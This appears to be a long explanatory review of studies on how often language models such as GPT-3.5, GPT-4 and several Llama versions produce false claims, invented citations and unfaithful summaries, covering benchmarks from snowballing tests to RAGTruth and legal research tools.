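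Hu and colleagues also trained models to favour steps that agree across several attempts at the same problem. This training reduced Qwen's errors on facts it could supply separately, from 22.8% of all answers to 16.9%. Llama 3 8B averaged 45.5% on seven benchmarks after the same training, compared with 43.3% after a standard version of the method. Anyone who runs Llama could apply the five-stage test to it, since the test requires only the model's written answers.

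### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, had earlier used separate questions to study GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Primes: whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The right answer is always yes.
- Senators: whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer is always no.
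- Flights: whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights. The right answer is always no.

A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a false claim to support it, such as a claim about a factor, a senator or a flight. The researchers asked the same model about that claim in a new session. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685). In a separate session, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

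GPT-3.5 opened with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 39.87% across the three sets, and it identified 67.37% of its own false claims as false when asked separately. That second average hides a wide range, from 97% for flights to 37% for primes. In most of its errors on primes, then, GPT-3.5 also accepted the false factor when asked about it alone, so those errors do not count as snowballing. (The paper's count for senators, 98 of 153, is 64% rather than the 68.6% it prints, so the average should be about 66%.)

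The accuracy figures partly reflect a model's tendency to favor "Yes" or "No", because every question in a set has the same right answer. A model that always answered "No" would score 0% on primes and 100% on senators and flights without doing any reasoning.

Committing to an answer first causes errors because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the first token is "Yes" or "No", the model has to settle the whole question with that computation. Finding a route means following one flight after another, and testing whether a number is prime can take many divisions. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work on transformers, the network design that GPT and Llama models use. This work implies that a transformer cannot solve large problems of these two types in a single step, assuming some standard conjectures about computation are true. The explanation fits the senator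 questions less well.

Once the model has produced "Yes", it predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes that word. An explanation that follows "Yes" normally supports it, and published writing seldom includes the mistakes that its authors corrected in drafts. The model is therefore most likely to name a flight or a senator that would make "Yes" true. Raising the sampling temperature did little to help. GPT-3.5's average error rate was 58.5% at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 60.1% at zero.

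Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The effect was large for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2 70B chat, a model that Zhang and colleagues added in the 2024 conference version of their paper.

| Error rate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, step by step | Llama 2 70B chat | Llama 2 70B chat, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
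| Primes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 49.6% | 73.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 60.1% | 9.4% | 66.7% | 66.9% |

Without the added instruction, Llama 2 identified 94% of its own false claims when asked separately. This figure covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many true claims Llama 2 would have rejected. A model that tended to reject whatever it was asked about would also score well.

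The improvement in GPT-3.5 was also fragile. The researchers combined three questions into one, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime, and kept the step-by-step instruction. Based on the rates in the table, if errors on the three parts were independent, GPT-3.5 would get about 1% of the combined prime questions wrong, none of the senator questions and 62% of the flight questions. It actually got 43%, 40% and 98% wrong. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

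Working step by step can also introduce an error that leads to more errors. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the nonexistent flight in its next step.

GPT-3.5 changed during the study. The main results date from April and May 2023. When the researchers repeated the original questions in March 2024, the average error rate had risen from 60% to 89%.

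*The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 paper, tracks errors through chains of AI agents in which each agent works on the previous one's output. With the same checking tools, 58.4% of false claims survived a single check at the end, while 16.2% survived checks at every handover. A tool that passes text through several models would therefore do better to check it early, before later stages build on a mistake.

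### Puzzles that supply every fact

A puzzle that requires no outside facts is a cleaner test of reasoning. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used one in which a girl called Alice has N brothers and "she also has M sisters". The model has to work out how many sisters one of the brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and three sets of instructions, and ran each combination at least 30 times. Averaged over all combinations, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 43% and Llama 2 70B chat 30%. Llama 3 8B, a newer but much smaller model, scored close to zero. The most common mistake was to answer M, which leaves Alice out.

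Three control questions helped rule out simpler explanations. One described the same kind of family and asked how many girls it had in total, so the answer was also M + 1. Nearly all the tested models got the controls right nearly every time, so they could read the description, treat Alice as a girl and add one. They failed when they had to work out the answer from the brother's position.

Results also depended heavily on the numbers in the question. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised average scores, although the question already referred to her as "she". In the versions where models did badly, the most frequent answer was wrong, so taking a majority vote over many runs would not have helped.

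The weaker models sometimes made a series of mistakes that happened to end on the right number, and the researchers corrected the scores for these answers by hand. Wrong answers often came with a persuasive explanation. When told to double-check its work, Claude 3 Opus sometimes reported finding no mistakes in a wrong solution.

One family puzzle is a narrow basis for judging reasoning in general, and the researchers acknowledge testing few variations. They compare their results with GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues that changes details such as the numbers in GSM8K problems. Llama 3 8B averaged more than 69% on GSM-Symbolic but less than 15% on the Alice puzzle. GPT-4o's scores varied by 7 percentage points between versions of the GSM-Symbolic problems and by 67 between versions of the Alice puzzle.

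Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many GSM8K-style problems in training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alice puzzles and showed that such exposure can inflate scores. The model's scores on those puzzles rose from very low to very high, but fell sharply on slightly different ones. The Alice puzzle may also be better at triggering errors. In either case, a good benchmark score does not guarantee that a model can handle a small change to an easy question.

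Models that reason at length before answering do better. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, solved a harder puzzle about cousins almost every time, while Llama 3.1 405B solved it about 10% of the time or less. On a puzzle about two groups of colleagues, though, o1-preview's success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% when only one number in the puzzle changed. These scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than o1-preview, but they are still relevant to tools that run the older Llama models. The 13-point fall in the longer-reasoning Qwen model also suggests that small models can still go wrong over details that should not matter.

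### When models retract their errors

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often models correct a false claim within the same answer, without prompting from the user, when they can identify it as false in a new session. They asked models to name people who met certain conditions, such as a politician born in New York City or a child of a named parent, and collected the wrong answers. They kept only those that a model contradicted when asked separately, for example by giving a different birthplace for the politician it had named. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

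Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers on the first type of question and 15% on the second. Two other small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo2 7B, retracted between 1.5% and 13% of theirs. Of the answers Llama retracted, 90% were wrong on the first type of question and 77% on the second.

Yang and Jia looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish true from false answers to unrelated quiz questions, then applied it to the activity just after the model's answer. The classifier predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. It often labeled an answer true even though the model contradicted that answer in a separate session.

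When the researchers pushed the signal towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including many correct ones. Pushing it towards "true" almost eliminated retractions.

Part of the problem is that the model stops too soon. Llama ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of cases on the first type of question. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, raised the retraction rate for wrong answers from 26% to 57%. This made no real difference on questions about parents and children.

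Fine-tuning worked better. After training on answers labelled as correct or incorrect, Llama retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the first type of question and 90% on the second. However, about one in five of its retractions on the first type were of correct answers. The test questions also resembled the training questions, so the gain may be smaller on other subjects.

Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length, because these often interrupt themselves to reject an answer. Their results therefore apply to models that answer directly, as most versions of Llama do. A tool built on such a model cannot rely on it to correct itself within a reply, but the tool's software could extract each claim and check it in a new session. The developer would first need to measure how often this method rejects true claims and how often it catches false ones.

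## How often factual claims are false

Five studies from 2023 and 2024 tested how often GPT-3.5 gives false information when it answers without source documents. Their headline figures range from 20% to 69%. These figures can all be right because the studies asked about different subjects, counted different things and treated abstentions differently.

### Questions about court cases

The highest figure comes from a study of questions about American law, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). It sampled 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts. It then ran more than 800,000 queries across 14 tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0613), GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview), Google's PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) and Llama 2 13B chat.

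On the nine tasks whose correct answers came from legal databases, GPT-4 gave false answers to 58% of questions, GPT-3.5 to 69%, and Llama 2 to 88%. These percentages are of all questions, including those a model declined to answer, so abstaining lowered a model's rate as much as answering correctly did.

The table shows GPT-3.5's results. In the first nine rows, each query included three worked examples. The last five rows, where queries had no worked examples, show how often two answers to the same question contradicted each other. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

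| What GPT-3.5 had to supply | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the case exists | 3% | 2% | 0.4% |
| The court that decided it | 0% | 64% | 87% |
| Its citation (volume and page) | 64% | 92% | 94% |
| The author of the majority opinion | 83% | 97% | 94% |
| Whether the court affirmed or reversed | 50% | 49% | – |
| A quotation from the opinion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
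| An earlier case that the opinion cites | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| The year a later decision overruled it | 98% | – | – |
| Whether two cases agree | 46% | – | – |
| Factual background (contradictions) | 70% | 81% | 67% |
| Procedural posture (contradictions) | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Subsequent history (contradictions) | 22% | 36% | 30% |
| Core legal question (contradictions) | 86% | 88% | 72% |
| Central holding (contradictions) | 73% | 87% | 73% |

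Some of the low error rates are misleading. GPT-3.5 always named the Supreme Court correctly, but the citation in the question revealed the answer, because only Supreme Court decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*. It was usually wrong when it had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. An error rate of 50% on whether a court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision is no better than random guessing.

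GPT-3.5 nearly always answered yes when asked whether a case existed in a task where every case was real, so its high accuracy there didn't show that it could tell real cases from fake ones. When the researchers made up cases with plausible names and citations, it confirmed 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases, 80% of the fake appeals cases and 97% of the fake district cases. Llama 2 made the opposite error, denying the existence of virtually all the real cases when its queries included worked examples.

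### What a contradiction proves

Dahl and colleagues had no reference answers for the last five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding (the legal principle it established). So they took 100 cases from each level of court, sampled two answers per question at a temperature of 1, and used GPT-4 to check whether they contradicted each other. GPT-4's judgments matched those of two of the researchers about as closely as the two researchers' judgments matched each other.

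When a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one is false. Matching answers can still be false, since a model can repeat the same mistake. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself on the subsequent history of only 8% of Supreme Court cases, because it tended to state that the litigation had ended at the Supreme Court. The Court often sends cases back to lower courts, so many of those consistent answers could be wrong.

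When a model gives two contradictory answers to a question, at least one of them is false. The share of contradictory pairs is therefore a lower bound on the share of questions with at least one false answer, and half that share is a lower bound on the share of all answers that are false. The researchers treat the full share as a lower bound on the error rate, which is correct only if the rate counts questions rather than individual answers. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on the central holdings of 87% of appeals cases, so at least 43.5% of those answers were false, and the true rate could be far higher.

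### False premises and certainty

People new to a subject often ask questions that contain a mistake. To imitate this, Dahl and colleagues asked the models what a judge had argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it never overruled. Each test used 1,000 cases per court.

GPT-3.5 described a nonexistent dissent in 34% of Supreme Court cases and 41% of appeals cases, and it gave a year for a nonexistent overruling 82% of the time. GPT-4 did worse on the dissents (69% and 84%) but better on the overrulings (53%). Llama 2 accepted the false premise less than 3% of the time, but this figure understates its errors. It often rejected the premise by stating that a real case or judge did not exist, and the scoring counted this as a success.

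The researchers also estimated each model's confidence by sampling ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and measuring the share that matched its temperature-zero answer. All the models were overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was right more often than GPT-3.5, but its confidence was a poorer guide to when it was wrong. Asking the same question several times and trusting a consistent answer is therefore a weak safeguard against legal errors.

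### Invented references

Scholarly references are easier to check than legal holdings, because a work either exists or doesn't. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews in the first week of April 2023. The reviews covered 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched library databases, publishers' websites and other sources for every work in the bibliographies.

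GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the 222 references it gave, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. A reference counted as real if its title and authors matched, or nearly matched, those of an actual work. Of GPT-3.5's 101 real references, 43% had a substantive error, such as a wrong date or page number, so only about 58 of the 222 (26%) were both real and free of such errors.

GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it listed but only 23% of the books. Book titles may appear more often in training text than article titles, which would make them easier to reproduce. Nearly all the invented articles named a real journal, so a reader who checked only that the journal existed would have accepted them. One of GPT-3.5's 42 reviews included a caveat that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources.

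Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, tested a much narrower subject. They asked chatbots to find trials that met the criteria of 11 published reviews of clinical trials on the rotator cuff, a group of muscles and tendons in the shoulder. The ChatGPT versions dated from 19 July 2023. Of the 139 references GPT-3.5 returned, 55 (39.6%) counted as hallucinated, compared with 34 of 119 (28.6%) for GPT-4.

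In that study, a reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A real paper cited with the wrong first author and year would count, although Walters and Wilder might have classed it as a real work with errors. The two rates, 55% and 39.6%, are based on different definitions as well as different subjects.

Many of the real references were also not what the prompt asked for. It asked for randomised trials, but only 33 of GPT-3.5's 84 real references were to such trials, and only 13 of the 139 references appeared in the published reviews. The model also gave the correct DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, for just 16% of the real papers. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o, a later model, got 51 of 141 DOIs for real articles wrong.

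Small samples add to the variation between studies. Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies of ChatGPT, in which the share of invented references ranged from 17% to 94%. The 94% figure is based on only 18 references in geography. Across all six studies, 51% of the 732 references were invented.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph can contain a dozen true statements and one false one, so marking the whole paragraph right or wrong doesn't show how much of it is true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each text into short statements that each convey one piece of information. The sentence "Ada Lovelace, born in London in 1815, was the daughter of the poet Byron" would become four claims: she was born in London, she was born in 1815, her father was Byron, and Byron was a poet.

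The researchers asked each model for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. The GPT-3.5 model davinci-003 first listed the claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked every claim against English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of all its claims marked as supported. A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out the requests it declined to answer.

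ChatGPT scored 58.3%, made about 35 claims per biography, and abstained on 14% of the people. The older davinci-003 scored 42.5% and almost never abstained. The paper does not give ChatGPT's version number.

About 32% of ChatGPT's claims had no support in Wikipedia, and another 10% were irrelevant, mostly because they depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since Wikipedia leaves out a good deal about most people's lives, so the combined 42% is not the share of claims that were false. Every model's accuracy fell towards the end of a biography. Snowballing may be part of the reason, but biographies also usually open with the facts that training text repeats most, such as nationality and profession.

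Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic checker that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and uses a model to check each claim against them. Its best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores on the three systems that people had already checked. The researchers then used it on biographies of 500 other people. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models that other developers built on the first Llama, scored around 40%.

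Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) counted whole responses instead in *HaluEval*, and their rate is the lowest of the five headline figures. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo three times on each of the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca and kept the 5,000 instructions for which the three responses differed most. Human annotators found false, unverifiable or irrelevant content in 977 responses, or 19.5%.

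Varying responses are a sign that a model is making things up, so this selection should have raised the rate. The rate is probably low because many everyday instructions call for few specific facts. The figure isn't a good estimate of GPT-3.5's general error rate, because the sample is unrepresentative by design.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was also poor at recognising false content. When Li and colleagues showed it question-and-answer pairs and asked whether the answer contained invented information, it was right 62.6% of the time. Llama 2 7B chat was right 49.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

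### Later Llama models

Llama models from 2024 declined to answer far more readily than GPT-3.5, though to varying degrees. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used short questions based on Wikipedia pages, such as who played flute on a particular recording. Software wrote 5,000 new questions for each run so that models could not have memorised them, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

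The researchers' "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of attempted answers. They reported the numbers of right answers and abstentions, and the percentages for attempted answers. The table also includes the other rates, calculated from those figures. All the Llama models are instruction-tuned.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempted answers | Wrong-when-not-right rate |
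|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 8 | 83 | 48% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 | 18 | 52 | 37% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32 | 12 | 57 | 27% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53 | 43 | 4 | 45% | 91% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest wrong answers because it answered very few questions. When it answered, it was wrong almost half the time. GPT-4o gave the most right answers and the most wrong ones.

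Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and a few months newer. If a company had replaced Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3 in a quiz tool and changed nothing else, users would have received a third more right answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. An error rate measured on the old model would have been badly out of date.

The models abstained much less when the researchers asked for at least a paragraph. On 250 such prompts, Llama 3.1 405B abstained 9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B less than 1%. Wikipedia supported an average of 57% of the claims in an answer from the 405B model, compared with 52% for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models probably abstained less partly because the subjects were easier, since these prompts left out the more obscure Wikipedia pages that the short questions had covered. A model asked for a paragraph may also be able to write in general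 terms when it lacks the details.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) also found in *AA-Omniscience* that Llama 3.1 405B rarely guessed. Their benchmark, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools or documents and are told to answer only if confident. The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, two newer models with greater general ability.

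### Why the figures differ so much

Within a single test, the error rate can vary widely with how obscure the subject is. In the biographies, 80% of ChatGPT's claims were supported for the people who appear most often in training text, but only 16% were for the rarest. Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern among Supreme Court cases, where GPT-3.5 made errors much less often on roughly the most prominent tenth. The models did best on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest.

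Because the legal study sampled cases at random, most of them were obscure. Its 69% figure probably overstates how often a student would get wrong answers about landmark decisions. It may be more accurate for someone with a dispute in a district court, where most federal cases begin. The AA-Omniscience questions are also hard, because the developers tested them on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult. Everyday questions are much less likely to produce errors.

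Whether errors are counted per claim or per biography matters almost as much. If each of the 35 claims in a typical ChatGPT biography had an independent 3% chance of being false, 66% of the biographies would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.97³⁵). Real errors tend to occur together, so the share of biographies with an error would be lower in practice, but still many times the 3% rate per claim. A tool maker could truthfully advertise either figure.

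A model's error rate can change with how often it abstains, even when its knowledge stays the same. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from a Supreme Court opinion, it abstained 77% of the time and gave a false quotation 23% of the time. When they added three worked examples to the query, it stopped abstaining and its error rate rose to 100%. It produced essentially no correct quotations under either condition.

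The effect is large enough to change the study's main result. A simple average of the published results for the nine tasks gives GPT-3.5 an error rate of 69% with worked examples and 53% without them, and most of the difference comes from the quotations. The researchers preferred the version with examples because it reveals more of what a model can recall, but typing a question into a chatbot is closer to the version without them.

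### The position in late 2026

Newer models know more, but some still guess often. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, which means that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get fully right, or about 49% of all the questions. (This is nearly the same as the wrong-when-not-right rate, except that partly correct answers also count in the denominator.)

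A year later, in November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (also at maximum effort), 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A model's age and general ability don't fully explain these differences. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had a rate of only 26%, although it got just 16% of the questions right. How readily a model guesses seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, and a tool maker cannot infer it from the model's position in a general ranking.

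The hallucination rate also excludes questions that a model answers correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore isn't directly comparable to GPT-3.5's 69% in law, which is a share of all questions on a different test.

Rates of invented references allow a rougher comparison between old and new models. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that ChatGPT-5 invented 195 (7.1%) of the 2,736 references it gave for questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. An earlier study that used a different guideline found a rate of 7.9% for GPT-4o mini. Both rates are far below the 40% and 55% for GPT-3.5, though differences in subject and in access to web browsing may explain part of the gap. Fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in every detail, so a reader still had to check each one. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented references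 from every chatbot it tested except OpenEvidence, a specialist medical tool.

None of these figures measures whether a model that answers correctly once will do so again. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (24 November 2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people and based on ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

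Even a small error rate can produce a gap of this size. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries would get all five right only 86% of the time. The stricter measure is often more relevant for a tool with many users, because different people will ask the same question in slightly different words.

The exam is a weaker guide to factual claims in particular, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and many deployed tools handle only text. None of the five GPT-3.5 studies reported how often the model gave the right answer every time, so they contain no equivalent figure.

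## Errors in tools that look up documents

Most of the error rates above describe models that answered from memory. Many deployed tools look up documents instead, so the model has less to recall, but it can give a wrong answer even when its input contains the right document.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks "how to prepare to get an ultrasound?" One retrieved passage recommends having a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks". The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks as the time to book "for the best pictures". If the passage is right, a user who books for week 21 will have the scan three weeks too early for the best pictures.

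### From the question to the citation

A retrieval tool starts with a query, usually the user's question, and a poor query can lead to a false claim. The ultrasound question doesn't specify the kind of scan, so a search could easily return good advice about the wrong one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. One question was whether a court should grant an airline's request to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved documents about requests for dismissal in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, and the tool had probably searched without first identifying the legal issue.

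In the next step, many search programs convert the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the closest matches. A match can have similar wording to the query but concern something different. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal concept. A model that accurately repeats such a source makes a factual error but not a faithfulness error.

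The tool then chooses passages from the documents. If it had cut the ultrasound passage off after "20 and 32 weeks", the model's answer would have matched its input and still been factually wrong. Passages can also be out of date. In an answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that was still valid, but repeated its description of an older ruling that the Supreme Court had since overturned.

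The tool combines the passages, the question and its own instructions into a prompt. Niu and colleagues instructed the models to answer only from the passages, and to reply that they could not answer if the passages lacked the information. Without such instructions, a model is freer to fill gaps from memory. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may also follow a general rule that was common in its training text instead of an exception in the retrieved passage. This would be a faithfulness error.

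The ultrasound error happened at the next stage, when the model generated its answer. The passage contained both ranges, and the model attached the wrong one to "the best pictures". This is a faithfulness error, and also a factual error if the passage is right. It is arguably a reasoning error too, since the advice does not follow from the passage.

Tools can also cite sources that do not support their answers. A link from the ultrasound answer to its source would have led to a relevant page that contradicted the answer. A true answer can also have a bad citation. Magesh and colleagues imagine a tool that correctly reports a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The citation is a faithfulness error because the case does not support the claim.

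### What annotators marked in RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests how well models use documents, not how well a tool finds them, because the researchers supplied the documents themselves. Six models each responded to 2,965 inputs of three kinds:

- Questions: 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages.
- Business descriptions: 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues, each with structured data (such as whether it takes reservations) and up to three customer reviews.
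- News summaries: 943 articles.

Two annotators independently read each of the 17,790 responses and marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or was not supported by it. They agreed on whether a response contained such text 91.8% of the time, and a third review settled large differences. The table shows the share of responses with at least one marked error, calculated from the published counts.

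| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 5% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |

GPT-3.5 did far better than any Llama 2 model. A company that built the same document tool on Llama 2 70B instead could have expected about four times as many flawed answers to everyday questions. (The researchers ran a compressed copy of the 70B model, which may have made it slightly worse.)

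The high rates for business descriptions partly reflect a marking rule. Some models treated blank fields in the data as a "no", and the annotators counted this as an error. These errors account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked errors in these descriptions, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without the rule, GPT-4 would have done better than GPT-3.5 on this task.

The annotators sorted the errors into four types:

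- Evident conflict: the data show that a restaurant does not take reservations, and the description says that it does.
- Subtle conflict: an article mentions a ban on "disparaging" trademarks, and the summary changes the word to "disqualified".
- Evident unsupported addition: the data list takeaway meals, and the model adds delivery.
- Subtle unsupported addition: a recipe calls for onions, and the model writes "cooked onions".

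Unsupported additions were much more common than conflicts like the ultrasound error, especially in answers to questions. Some of the additions may be true. The annotators noted this possibility for 33 of the 89 errors they marked in GPT-3.5's answers to questions. The table therefore shows rates of faithfulness errors, and the rates of factual errors could be lower.

Niu and colleagues also tested automatic checkers on 450 of the inputs. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the flawed responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged had no marked error. A version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers trained on RAGTruth caught 81%, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

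They then used the trained checker to choose between responses from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Choosing at random gave a flawed response 52% of the time. Accepting only responses in which the checker found no errors cut this to 19%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs with no acceptable response. A tool using this method would have to abstain on those inputs or generate more responses. Researchers still use the dataset to test new checkers, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

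### What summarisation leaderboards measure

Human annotation is slow, so public rankings usually rely on an automatic grader. The best-known ranking in this area is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and asked for a summary based only on the text. Vectara's grading model then judged whether each summary was consistent with its document. The published rate is the share of a model's summaries judged inconsistent, counting only the 831 documents that every model summarised.

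The table compares the first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from 1 November 2023, with the edition of 12 August 2025. The first edition used an earlier grader.

| Model | November 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5.4% |
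| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 4.6% |

GPT-3.5's rate nearly halved between the two editions, while Llama 2 7B's doubled. These shifts probably came from a change in the grader. Each model's average summary length is the same in both editions to a tenth of a word, which suggests that Vectara regraded the same summaries.

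Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of them Vectara staff, measured how reliable such graders are in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. On four sets of summaries that people had labelled, the open version of Vectara's newer grader averaged 66% when it judged whole summaries. Guessing would score 50%, and the best method in the comparison averaged 77%.

In *RAGTruth*, annotators found errors in 46% of Llama 2 7B's news summaries, four times the leaderboard's later figure. They marked even small additions, and the leaderboard's articles are short, with a median of about 217 words. Human judgements do support GPT-3.5's good position on the leaderboard. In *FaithBench*, experts labelled summaries that automatic graders had disagreed about, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o made the fewest errors of ten models.

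A low rate on this kind of test is weak evidence of how accurately a model answers from memory, because the document supplies every fact the model needs. A model could score perfectly by copying the first sentence. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, had a rate of 3.7%, slightly lower than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which is hundreds of times larger and can store far more facts. GPT-3.5's rate of 1.9% is also consistent with its false answers to 69% of legal questions in the study by Dahl and colleagues, where it had no documents to use.

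Vectara calls its test "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall", but these results do not support that. Its original announcement, *Cut the Bull*, made the narrower claim that the test estimates how accurate a retrieval tool will be when its search results are accurate, which is easier to defend. Vectara has since moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, including longer and more complex ones (Awadallah and Mendelevitch, *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*). Scores on the old and new sets are not comparable.

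### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested complete tools, including the search. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests began:

- 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation
- 70 about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 that contained a false premise

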